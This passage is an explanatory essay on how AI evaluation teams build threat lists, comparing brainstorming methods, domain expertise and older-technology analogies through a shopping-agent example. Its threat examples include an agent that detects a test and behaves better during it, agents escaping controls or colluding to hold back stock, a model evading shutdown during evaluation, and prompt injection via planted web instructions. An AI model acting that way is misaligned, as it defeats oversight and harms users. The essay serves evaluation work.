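# How AI evaluation teams find threats: structured and open brainstorming, expert knowledge and analogies from older technologies

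## What a list of threats is for and how a team draws one up

An AI evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The evaluation team runs these tests and may work for the developer, a government institute or an outside firm. Much of its work concerns dangers, such as a system helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network, or losing its user's money. Because no team can test for harm in general, each test needs a particular harm, a way it could happen and something to count. The team therefore needs a list of threats before it writes the first test.

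The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls drawing up such a list risk identification. Its vocabulary standard defines this as the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks" (quoted in Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). The description should cover the sources of a risk, the events that could follow, their causes and their possible consequences. An organisation using the general standard ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) then analyses how likely and how serious each risk is, and evaluates the result against criteria it has set to decide what to do. An earlier edition warns that a risk nobody identifies during identification "will not be included in further analysis" (ISO, 2009).

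A clean set of AI test results therefore covers only the threats on the list. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing whether language models can help with dangerous misuse, lists what its threat model excludes: tampering with training data, the behaviour of autonomous agents over long tasks, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. A model could do well on every test in the framework and still send its user's savings to a stranger because of instructions planted in a web page. Anyone who reads the exclusions knows to look for that risk elsewhere, but a harm that nobody thought of will be missing from both the threat list and the exclusions.

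In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize some published safety arguments for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) because, in their reading, these arguments rest on the developer's failure to find problems at the time of release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the planes stayed up during tests.

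### An agent that browses, runs code and buys

Suppose that a company is about to offer the public an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task in several steps with tools of its own. This one can browse the web, run code and place orders for its user. Such products exist. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the launch page for a product of July 2025, suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. The evaluation team sits down and within a few minutes has written this:

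1. The agent buys the wrong thing, or buys the right thing ten times.
2. A web page contains instructions meant for the agent, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes.
3. A user has the agent order something dangerous, such as a weapon or the ingredients of a drug.
4. The agent accepts a contract for its user without reading it.
5. A user has the agent write and run code that breaks into other people's computers.
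6. …

These threats are plausible. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave agents ordinary-looking instructions. One agent chose a machine gun in an online weapons shop, added it to the basket and went to the checkout, but did not enter payment details. In another run, the agent ticked the box and clicked "Agree & Install" on a user agreement with exploitative clauses. Each example is a single recorded run, so it shows that the behavior can happen but not how often.

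OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report on an earlier browsing agent, sorts such threats by where the fault lies: the user asks for something harmful, the model makes a mistake, or the website is hostile. A team can use a set of categories like this, called a taxonomy, as a checklist. The weapon and the break-in belong under the user, the wrong purchase under the model, and the planted instructions under the website. The unread contract falls somewhere between the model and the website. But these categories give a team no reason to think of harm in which nobody is at fault. For example, a hundred thousand obedient agents could read the same rumour of a shortage and empty the pharmacies of a medicine in one afternoon. Every entry on the list above concerns one agent and one user, although the team never decided to limit it that way. The sixth line is still blank because the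 team has not yet used any method for finding threats.

### From a threat to a test

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a capability, a defect or a condition of use. A threat scenario is a chain of steps that leads from the AI system, and from an actor if there is one, to a stated harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) insist on distinguishing the two. They argue that a model's capabilities are sources of risk and not risks themselves, so a high score on a hacking test can inform an estimate of harm but cannot replace it.

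Sources differ on whether a threat must involve someone who means harm. Touzet and colleagues reserve "threat modelling" for chains that usually include such a person. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also distinguishes threat modelling from risk modelling, because the first implies a threat actor and some AI risks have no clear one. ISO's vocabulary is broader still and covers opportunities as well as threats, though its *Risk management* (2022) allows a discipline to substitute its own terms. An evaluation team has to test for accidents as well as attacks, so both belong on its list of threats.

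A wrong purchase is a useful threat to trace step by step, because OpenAI published most of the path from hazard to harm for Operator. The hazard is that the agent can complete a purchase and sometimes misreads a page or a request. In the scenario, a user asks for dinner, and the agent opens a delivery site, picks the dish next to the right one and pays. The user discovers the mistake when the food arrives, which could be dangerous if someone eating has a nut allergy. Most of these steps would be the same if a person placed the order. The AI makes a difference when it chooses the dish and when it pays without anyone checking the basket. The behaviours to measure are therefore how often the agent errs on everyday tasks and how often it asks before it pays.

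OpenAI ran the agent without its safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, and counted 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including a wrong item in a food order, an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before it finalises actions such as purchases and emails. In a second test, with 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI judged that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Half a year later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) still listed wrong purchases as a risk, and reported that the newer agent, when tested, asked for confirmation before every financial transaction.

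These numbers come from 2025 models and are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Even for the 2025 models, 13 errors in 100 prompts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 21% for the true error rate. The prompts were based on how the company expected people to use the agent, so they left out any use that nobody there had foreseen. The confirmation rate measures only how often the agent asks for confirmation. The scenario also depends on whether a hurried user reads the question before clicking "yes", which would need its own test.

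Where a scenario does have an actor, the team must also decide who that is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which deals with models anyone can download, proposes matching the effort in the test to the skill of the imagined attacker. To imitate a beginner, testers might try only jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. To imitate an expert, they might also retrain the model, refine their prompts systematically and build extra software around it. A test with one tester in one session may understate what an organisation could do with several people over many sessions. For the weapon order, "a user" is too vague, because an agent that refuses a curious teenager every time may still serve a smuggling ring that splits the purchase over twenty accounts.

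A team can build such chains from either end. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes analysts who start from a severe outcome and ask how a model might enable it, and others who start from the model's capabilities and ask where they might lead. It recommends doing both. With the shopping agent, a team that starts from an emptied bank account will work back to planted instructions and forged shop fronts. If it starts from the agent's ability to run code, it will arrive at break-ins and perhaps at a script that deletes the user's own files. The Forum wants the finished scenario to name the tasks, model capabilities and other tools involved, which gives a team enough to begin writing a test. Some companies have committed to turning threat scenarios into tests. One developer's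 framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises new assessments whenever the company identifies new threat scenarios.

### How the team searches, and whose knowledge it uses

To fill the open line on its list, the team has to make two choices that people often treat as one. The first is the procedure. Unstructured brainstorming is free discussion of what could go wrong, with no fixed prompts, order or categories. In structured brainstorming, the group follows set prompts, steps or categories. The prompt may be a guideword, a fixed phrase such as "too much", "too late" or "wrong target" that the group applies to each part of the system in turn. Safety engineers have built several named workshop methods on this idea. When the group applies "too much" to the step "place the order", it finds the ten identical purchases already on the list. When it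 applies "wrong target", it finds a new threat, a parcel that goes to a former partner's address.

The other choice is where the team gets its knowledge. It can ask domain experts, who specialize in the field where the harm would occur, such as virology, network security or card fraud, and need not know anything about AI. It can also look at older technologies, whose failures are often recorded in a risk register, a maintained record of identified risks with their causes, consequences, controls and owners. An older technology's register or failure record is called an analogous risk register when a team uses it as a source of candidate threats for AI. For the shopping agent, online payment and automated share trading are obvious places to look. Or the team can study the AI system directly, by using it, probing it, reading its logs and reasoning from how it works.

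A team's choice of what material to use is separate from its choice of how structured the search should be, but the two are easily merged. Ziosi and colleagues write that organisations can identify risks from documented lists such as taxonomies, or "in a more open-ended manner" by consulting stakeholders and experts. This pairs documents with structure and experts with openness, although the same review goes on to describe workshops in which people answer fixed prompts. A fraud investigator can work through forty set questions, and a team can browse an archive of accidents without a plan. ISO's notes, reproduced in the Estonian glossary entry AKIT's *risk identification*, mention historical data, theoretical analysis, informed and expert opinions, and the needs of stakeholders. These are all kinds of material, and the notes don't specify how the group should search.

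Any procedure can go with any source, as the shopping agent shows:

| | Domain experts | Older technologies | Direct study of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | Fraud investigators spend an afternoon talking about how they would abuse the agent | The team swaps stories about trading programs and payment systems that went wrong | Testers use the agent for a week as they please and note whatever looks odd |
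| Structured | The same investigators take each step of a purchase in order and apply every guideword to it | The team goes through a payment company's risk register line by line and asks what each entry would mean for the agent | Testers run the agent with every tool on every type of website and log each departure from the instructions |

The distinction between the method and the participants determines what a comparison can prove. Suppose a company finds twice as many real threats in a guideword session with fraud investigators as in a free discussion among its own engineers. The difference could have come from the guidewords or the investigators, and the company can't tell which from this result. To test the method, it would have to use the same kind of people in both groups and change only the method. Claims that structured methods find more threats are therefore hard to interpret without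 knowing who took part.

### Two ways to get the list wrong

A team can miss a real threat or waste tests on an implausible one. Realistic tests are scarce because they are slow and expensive, especially, as Ziosi and colleagues note, when they need many qualified participants or a lot of computing power. If a team spends a month testing whether the agent could corner the world wheat market by ordering flour, it has a month less to test the agent against forged shop fronts. The Frontier Model Forum warns developers against becoming overly speculative, but it also points out that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, so low probability alone is not a reason to remove an entry. A threat is implausible when no chain of steps could actually lead to the harm.

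A wasted test is easier to catch than a missed threat, because it leaves an entry in the register, a bill for the work and a report with no findings, and a sceptical colleague can object to any of these. A missed threat leaves no such record, and the final report looks just like one from a team that missed nothing. The team usually learns of the gap from outside, through another team with a different list, a user's complaint or an accident. Even a weak test of a listed threat is a lesser problem, because somebody can later test it harder. OpenAI, for example, says its own capability tests give a lower bound, since other prompts or longer runs might reveal more capability. If the register also records how the team searched and under what assumptions, as Ziosi and colleagues recommend, later readers can see where nobody looked.

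Coverage is the share of the real threats that a method finds. Nobody can calculate it directly, because the full set of real threats is unknown, but comparing two separate lists gives an estimate. Suppose one team finds 20 real threats, another team working alone finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's threats. If it also found two-thirds of all real threats, there are about 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. Real teams tend to think of the same obvious threats first, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total, so the method usually makes coverage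 look better than it is.

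## The arguments: how far old knowledge of risk carries over to AI

A fraud investigator who has never used an AI agent can still name many ways to steal from people who do. The more of this knowledge that still holds when an AI system does part of the work, the more of its threat list an evaluation team should leave to such specialists. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much holds, and each side's case is stronger for some threats than for others.

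### The case for existing expertise

The argument for starting from existing specialists has three premises:

1. Most harms from AI would end in systems that AI did not create, such as bodies, computer networks, markets and institutions.
2. Specialists in these systems know what holds attackers back and what keeps accidents small.
3. Whoever knows these limits can tell which of them AI would have to remove before the harm could happen.

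The first premise holds for almost everything on the shopping agent's list, since the money leaves an ordinary bank account and the parcel arrives at an ordinary house. It also holds for far worse harms. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan grant in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that AI may make dangerous biological information easier to get. But an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and people who have worked in such laboratories know how hard these are to get.

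The premise weakens as AI moves into the systems themselves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. If most doctors in a city check their treatment plans with the same model, they can all make the same mistake in the same week, whereas specialists in medical error have mostly studied mistakes that doctors make separately.

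A little direct evidence supports the second premise. While estimating the risk of cyberattacks without AI for *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. With one expert and three planted errors, this is more a demonstration than a measurement, and it concerns only the old limits, where an expert would be expected to do well.

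The third premise is the weakest. An expert may know that attackers lack time to study their victims without knowing whether a given model can do that work for them. Murray and colleagues found so few people who understand both AI and the relevant field of harm that they also tried language models as stand-in experts. Some limits on attackers are also so familiar that no specialist would think to list them. For example, no thief spends a month befriending each of a bank's customers, because it would never be profitable. A fraud investigator may never have thought of this limit as a protection, but an AI system that can hold ten thousand friendly conversations at once could remove it.

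### "Normal technology" and its critics

The best-known case for continuity is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" does not mean predictable.

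They argue that most of the harm from a technology comes from its use, and that use spreads slowly because organisations have to change how they work. Factories needed decades to gain much from electricity because they first had to rebuild around it. The slow spread leaves time to set up defences, many of which engineers invented long ago. One is least privilege, a rule in computer security that a program gets access only to what its task requires. Under this rule, the shopping agent would have a card with a spending limit and not the password to its user's bank.

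The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and careful users follow later. Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this in their May 2026 essay, where they accept that attackers can skip slow organisational change. Slow adoption therefore offers little reassurance about misuse. On that risk, their argument depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do.

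Kapoor and Narayanan have a precedent in the internet, which brought worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Attackers had the advantage for a while, and teenagers brought down large shopping sites. Defenders caught up through better patches, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. The precedent supports Kapoor and Narayanan over the long run, but an evaluation team works at the beginning of such a period, when the defences may not exist.

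Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it does not follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. This seems right, since a new disease can spread slowly and still be unfamiliar to every doctor who sees it.

*AI as Normal Technology* itself gives two good examples of missed threats. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own validation but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already suspected the condition. An early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. A statistician could have warned of the first failure. A team without any expert would have had a good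 chance of finding the second by applying the guideword "too much" to the length of a conversation.

The sharpest disagreement concerns misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled this out. AI Futures Project objects that forecasters also disagree sharply about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider speculative. It grants that an AI catastrophe is harder to forecast, but considers this only a difference of degree. It also argues that in early 2020 people should have acted on their best guess about COVID-19 instead of waiting for certainty. An evaluation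 team can treat "speculative" in this sense as a reason to put a risk on its list, because a risk that further observation could confirm or rule out is a good candidate for a test.

Since then, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped their controls. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) now place themselves on "a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities".

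### What has only a partial precedent

Ziosi and colleagues argue that frontier AI both amplifies existing risks and creates new kinds of challenges. They base the second claim on five features of AI, each of which has some precedent.

**One AI system can have many uses.** Safety standards ask a manufacturer to begin with the product's intended use. This works for a toaster, and for narrow AI, which does one kind of job. Ziosi and colleagues note that committees wrote most existing AI standards for narrow AI. A system that writes poems, computer code and purchase orders has no single intended use. The general-purpose computer is a precedent, but someone had to write a program for each new use and could consider what might go wrong before finishing it. A user can put an AI system to a new use just by typing a sentence.

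**Developers train a model's behaviour rather than specify it.** The writer Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying in 2026, considers AI abnormal because some of its risks emerge without even its developers knowing. Doctors have similarly long prescribed drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, relying on trials. But a drug has a few uses, so a trial can recruit the kind of patient who will take it, whereas people will use a general model in too many ways for anyone to test a representative sample.

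**AI systems act, and may behave differently in a test.** Autopilots also act, and Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it. That cheating was deliberate, so an investigator could look for the code and the people who ordered it. But an AI model might learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

**Many copies can interact.** Worms and trading programs also interacted, but they exchanged only code or prices, while AI agents can talk to each other. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately but contacted each other and divided up the work. Old expertise is still useful here, because investigators of corporate failures know how to examine the test environment and managers' decisions. Nguyen, Meyer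 and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that talk of rogue agents draws attention away from both.

**AI abilities change faster than expert knowledge.** According to Murray and colleagues, studies that compare people with and without a given model's help soon go out of date. Network defenders also face new attacks every week, but from people whose abilities stay roughly the same. Still, much expert knowledge remains true when a new model comes out, such as how a virus spreads or how a bank reverses a payment. The expert's opinion of what AI can do does go out of date, but a team can update it by testing the new model.

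### Capability, throughput and novelty

Some recent work on risk modelling sorts threats by what AI adds to them. The scheme comes from Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, who work at Google DeepMind:

- **Capability:** AI improves attackers' skills, so that more people can carry out sophisticated attacks.
- **Throughput:** AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale.
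- **Novelty:** autonomous systems create threats that did not exist before.

Rodriguez and colleagues started from old knowledge of cyberattacks. They went through more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical attack chains, and used incident data and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the steps that require the most resources from an attacker. Then they gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale. The model dates from early 2025, so this conclusion may well no longer hold. Another finding depends less on the model. By comparing AI tests with the record of ordinary attacks, the team found that the tests of the time concentrated on breaking in and neglected how an attacker studies the target beforehand, avoids detection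 and stays inside.

Murray and colleagues use the same sorting to decide which scenarios to model. In cybersecurity alone, they count 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They remove the implausible ones, favour those with a history, and then make sure that the rest cover all three ways in which AI can help. For each remaining scenario they estimate

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

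Suppose that 50 gangs each attempt 20 email frauds a year, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $100,000. The yearly harm is $5 million. If AI increases throughput, so that each gang attempts 60 frauds a year, the harm rises to $15 million. If AI also increases capability, so that another 50 gangs that could not write a convincing email before can now do the same, the harm reaches $30 million.

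A novel threat does not fit this calculation so easily, because there is no earlier figure to multiply. Murray and colleagues say that loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, has no baseline without AI. The line between the categories is also blurred. Murray and colleagues' example of a novel threat is an attacker who uses AI to strike so often and so widely that a previously adequate defence fails. More attacks are an increase in throughput, and the threat becomes novel only when they exceed what the defence can handle. A security specialist may know roughly where that limit is.

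### Three cases, step by step

**AI-written phishing.** In phishing, a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving away a password or money. Narayanan and Kapoor break a typical attack into steps much like these:

| Step | What held criminals back | What AI may add |
|---|---|---|
| Search social media for people who reveal a lot about themselves | Hours of reading for each victim | Throughput |
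| Write each of them a personal message | Time, and often a poor command of the language | Throughput, and capability for bad writers |
| Get the message past the filter and the victim to click | Email filters, browser warnings, staff training | Unclear: the defences remain, but a filter that looks for many identical messages will find fewer |
| Use the stolen password | Knowledge of the victim's systems, security controls | Capability for beginners, throughput for everyone |

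Nothing in the table requires a new science of AI risk. A specialist in email fraud could fill in the middle column from memory and would know what to measure in the last one, such as how many victims a criminal can research in an hour and how many of them click. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) supports this. It estimates that AI raised the risk in nearly all of the modelled attacks, for reasons that included personal emails and research on the victims. However, those reasons came from language models used in place of experts, so they may only repeat what people had already written about phishing.

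AI Futures Project doubts that we can learn much from phishing defences about AI far more capable than today's. Ordinary security assumes an attacker who will spend limited effort on each victim, and it would fail against a determined intelligence service. Both sides can be right because they have different attackers in mind. The table is a good starting point for assessing the threat from a criminal gang with a 2026 model.

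**A model that recognises a test.** Suppose training has left the shopping agent with a tendency to buy without asking. The evaluation team tests it in a fake shop. The agent picks up a sign that the shop is fake, perhaps a product called "Test Item 3", and asks before every purchase. The team approves the agent, the company releases it, and it starts spending users' money without asking.

The last step is familiar, because banks have set spending limits for decades, and such a limit stops an agent whether it is deceiving or making a mistake. The best part of Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that defences further along the chain work whatever the reason for the bad behaviour. The company's decision to release the agent is also familiar, because auditors know how an organisation comes to trust a flattering report.

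The middle step, where the agent tells the false shop from a real one, counts as novel because it has no attacker whose capability or throughput could rise. A payments expert would have no reason to think of it, so the team has to study the AI system directly to find this threat. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and they expect developers to detect it with the help of AI and by examining the inside of the model. Developers may succeed, but the same essay also relies on organisations giving a system important tasks only after it has done well on less important ones. That protection works only if good behaviour on the less important tasks predicts good behaviour on the important ones, which may not hold for a model that can tell them apart. An agent that can recognise a test would also cast doubt on the team's other results. For example,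 a 92% confirmation rate means little if the agent asks for confirmation more often when it notices a test.

**Many agents that trade with one another.** Thousands of households let agents buy and resell concert tickets, medicine or shares. Some agents read a rumour that a medicine is running short and buy it. Other agents see the price rise and buy too, and within an hour people who need the medicine cannot get it.

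Market specialists have seen much of this before. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse of share prices to which many believe high-speed trading programs contributed. New circuit breakers followed, which are rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. In the scenario, an exchange would know how to deal with both the speed of the agents, which is throughput, and an amateur who suddenly trades like a professional, which is a gain in capability.

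Two steps fall outside that experience. A circuit breaker needs an exchange that can halt trading, and no one can halt trading across ten thousand online shops. Agents that can talk to each other might also agree, for example, to hold back stock until the price rises, without any of their owners asking for it. Competition lawyers know how people form cartels, so they could suggest what to look for, but evaluators would have to test agents to find out whether they would do this and under what instructions.

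### What the steps leave out

In all three cases, old knowledge applies to some steps and not others, so it makes more sense to ask whether it applies to each step than whether it applies to AI as a whole. The label "normal technology" is too coarse for deciding who should work on the list. By going step by step, the team can assign the fraud investigator to the steps she knows and test the model on the steps nobody knows.

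But some dangers come from how steps are combined. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of phishing, searching profiles and writing a persuasive letter are each harmless, and the criminal does harm by combining them. A team that judged each step separately could approve every step and miss the danger.

Murray and colleagues raise a further problem with their own method. Experts who estimate small steps separately may each imagine a different attack. One might picture a mass mailing and estimate 100,000 letters, while another pictures a careful letter to a finance director and gives it a 20% chance of bringing in $1 million. Each estimate is reasonable, but multiplied together they give $20 billion for an attack that nobody could carry out. An overall estimate avoids this because everyone is judging the same outcome. Murray and colleagues do have their experts discuss their first estimates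 before revising them, which should expose some of these mismatches.

Interaction between agents is harder to correct for. Suppose that 1,000 trading agents each have a 1% chance of selling everything on a given day. If they decide independently, about ten will sell on a typical day, with little effect on the market. If they all run on the same model and react to the same rumour in the same way, none will sell on 99 days out of 100, and all thousand will sell on the remaining day. A test of a single agent gives 1% in both cases. Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose outcome would send an attack down a different path, and do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascades. For such threats, the team has to test the whole system as well as its parts, in this example by putting many agents in one simulated market and showing them all the same rumour.

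## How the structured methods work, step by step

An evaluation team does not have to invent its own search procedure. Engineers have looked for possible accidents in chemical plants, aircraft and power stations for decades, and many of their procedures need little more than a room, a patient facilitator and a worksheet. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, went through more than 100 techniques to see which would help companies that aim to build AI as capable as people. The ones that matter most for drawing up a list of threats differ in what the group starts from and what it ends up with:

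| Method | The group starts from | Who takes part | The group ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification workshop (HAZID) | A rough description of the system | A facilitator, developers, domain experts | A first list of hazards, with possible consequences and safeguards |
| Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) | A description of the whole process and a few guidewords | The same | Answers to a series of "what if" questions |
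| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A detailed account of what each step should do | A facilitator and people who know each step | A worksheet of deviations, causes and consequences |
| Scenario analysis | Trends and events that could change the system's surroundings | People from several fields | A few stories about the future and the risks in each |
| Fishbone diagram | One harm | People who know the technology, its users and the organisation | A drawing of causes and sub-causes |
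| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of parts | Engineers who know the parts | A worksheet of failures, part by part |
| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Losses that nobody would accept | Analysts, and the people who build and run the system | A list of unsafe commands and how they could come about |
| Taxonomy-led analysis | A set of categories | One assessor or, better, a team | Threat scenarios filed under the categories |

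One small action can show how each method works. A user has asked the shopping agent for a chocolate cake that serves twenty people, costs no more than $80 and arrives on Saturday. The agent has found a bakery and is about to place the order.

### Working forward from the order

A HAZID usually takes place early, when the system may be only a sketch. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the group brainstorms within a set structure and records, for each hazard, what might trigger it, what could follow, and which safeguards exist or are under discussion. An entry for the order might list the agent's ability to spend the user's money as the hazard, misreading a price as the event, the user overpaying as the consequence, and asking the user before paying as the safeguard.

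Such an entry is coarse, which is fine for a first meeting. A group can list the hazards of one bakery's website in a morning, but a general-purpose agent that can use any website has the hazards of all of them. So the group has to choose a few actions, such as placing an order, and it will learn nothing about the others.

SWIFT gives the discussion more direction by combining "what if" with guidewords such as "timing" or "amount". The group considers the process as a whole, which keeps the workshop fairly short. If the facilitator asks "What if the timing is wrong?", a baker might reply that her shop accepts Saturday orders only until noon on Thursday. A developer might then remember that the agent waits for the user's approval before it pays. If the user spends Thursday morning in meetings, the approval step, which is meant to prevent unwanted purchases, makes the order late.

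The baker and the developer could work this out because they knew the deadline and the waiting rule. The baker also knows what a human customer would do if the bakery's website were down, but the agent might wait, try another bakery or order a frozen cake from a supermarket, and the developer cannot tell which from the design. With a trained model, the team has to answer many "what if" questions by running tests after the workshop.

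HAZOP is slower and stricter. The group divides the process into elements, writes down what each element should achieve, and applies every guideword to it in turn. For each deviation that results, the group looks for causes and consequences. In this case, the agent should order one cake, the one the user approved, at the approved price, after she has said yes and before the deadline. The usual guidewords then give:

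| Guideword | Deviation when the agent places the order |
|---|---|
| No | The agent reports that it has ordered the cake, but the order never went through |
| More | It orders twenty cakes, one for each guest |
| Less | It orders a cake for two |
| As well as | The order also signs the user up for a monthly cake box |
| Part of | It orders the cake without the delivery |
| Reverse | It cancels a cake that the user had already ordered herself |
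| Other than | It orders a different cake, with nuts in it |
| Early | It pays before the user has agreed |
| Late | It pays after the deadline for Saturday |

The group still has to work through each row. For "early", it asks how an agent trained to ask first could pay before the user agrees. Some shops have a button that skips the checkout page and buys an item at once with a stored card. An agent that has learned to ask for approval at the checkout may press this button as though it only put the cake in the basket. The user would then own a cake she did not approve, because the agent never reached the step where it asks. The team can test for this by building a fake shop with such a button and counting how often the agent presses it without asking.

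HAZOP looks for deviations from what was intended, so the team has to know the intention first. In a chemical plant, where HAZOP comes from, the engineers know what pressure they designed each pipe for. An AI agent gets much of its purpose from the user's request, which may be vague. If the user writes "get what we need for the party", nobody can say how many cakes would count as "more". HAZOP works better on an AI system with a narrow job, and Koessler and Schuett cite a version that Zendel and colleagues made for computer vision in 2015. For a general-purpose system, a team can still use HAZOP on single actions whose purpose it can write down.

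In a scenario analysis, the group varies the system's surroundings, which these three kinds of workshop mostly take as they are today. The group picks a few driving forces, which are trends or events that could make a large difference, and combines their possible outcomes in every consistent way. For example, two forces with two outcomes each give up to four combinations. The group then writes a story for each combination and discusses what could go wrong in it.

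For the cake, one force might be whether shops welcome agents or try to keep them out, and the other might be whether users still read the agent's requests for approval. Suppose that shops welcome agents and users have stopped reading the requests. Bakeries write their pages for agents. They try out thousands of descriptions and keep the ones that sell best to agents, without planting any instructions. The agent starts buying a $79 cake for the user with an $80 limit and a $119 cake for the user with a $120 limit. Nobody complains, because each cake is within the user's budget.

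This scenario is a good candidate for a test, but not a forecast. Koessler and Schuett, citing an international standard on risk assessment techniques, report that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true. The method also gives no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the result depends on who takes part. Koessler and Schuett suggest also writing some scenarios about emergencies, such as a model leak, and asking what would follow. Writing scenarios is harder for general-purpose AI because the next model's ability is itself a driving force, and perhaps the hardest one to predict. Developers also often assess a model before other companies have built it into products, where many of the harms would first appear, as Ziosi and colleagues point out.

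### Working backward from a harm

To make a fishbone diagram, the group starts with one harm and works back to its causes. It writes the harm at the head of the fish and draws a bone for each category of causes, such as equipment, people, surroundings and procedures. Along each bone, it asks "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In Koessler and Schuett's example, the harm is a failed aircraft tyre. One cause is a mismatch between tyres, which can happen when somebody replaces an old tyre with a newer version.

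Suppose the harm is that a guest with a nut allergy eats the cake. On the model bone, the team writes that the agent chose the cake with the best reviews because the request mentioned chocolate and a price but not nuts. On the website bone, the bakery lists its allergens in a pop-up window, and the agent closes pop-ups to reach the page. On the user bone, she approved the order without thinking about nuts, although she would have asked about them at the counter. On the procedures bone, the agent's request for approval showed the price and address but no ingredients. The request left them out because the developers designed it to prevent unwanted payments.

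The agent asked for approval and received it, so a team that measures only how often the agent asks would count this order as a success. Based on the diagram, the team could also measure how often the request contains what the user needs to know.

A team can also draw a fishbone diagram for its own tests. Koessler and Schuett suggest asking how a model might avoid being shut down during an evaluation. The bones could include the researchers, whom the model might persuade not to shut it down, and the evaluation procedure, which might leave the model unwatched between shifts.

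They also warn that the diagram handles interactions poorly. Suppose that agents prefer the best-selling cake. Each purchase raises the cake's rank, which leads to more purchases. A fishbone diagram can't show this loop, and Koessler and Schuett consider it unsuitable for risks such as competition between AI companies, in which each company reacts to the others. If the group leaves out a category, it will also miss the causes that belong there. Sometimes the diagram only organizes what everybody already knew.

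With AI, the chain of whys can also end before the team finds a cause. A mechanic can examine the rubber to find out why a tyre burst, but there may be no line of code that explains why the agent preferred one cake to another. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers fit a model's inner structure to data and have no complete blueprint of its logic. If the team guesses that the reviews made the difference, it can change them and see whether the agent changes its choice, but this experiment takes longer than a workshop.

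### Parts that fail and commands that go wrong

FMEA takes a system apart. For each part, engineers list the ways it could fail, what would cause the failure and what the effects would be. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency, and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores to decide what to deal with first. With invented scores, part of the worksheet for the order might look like this:

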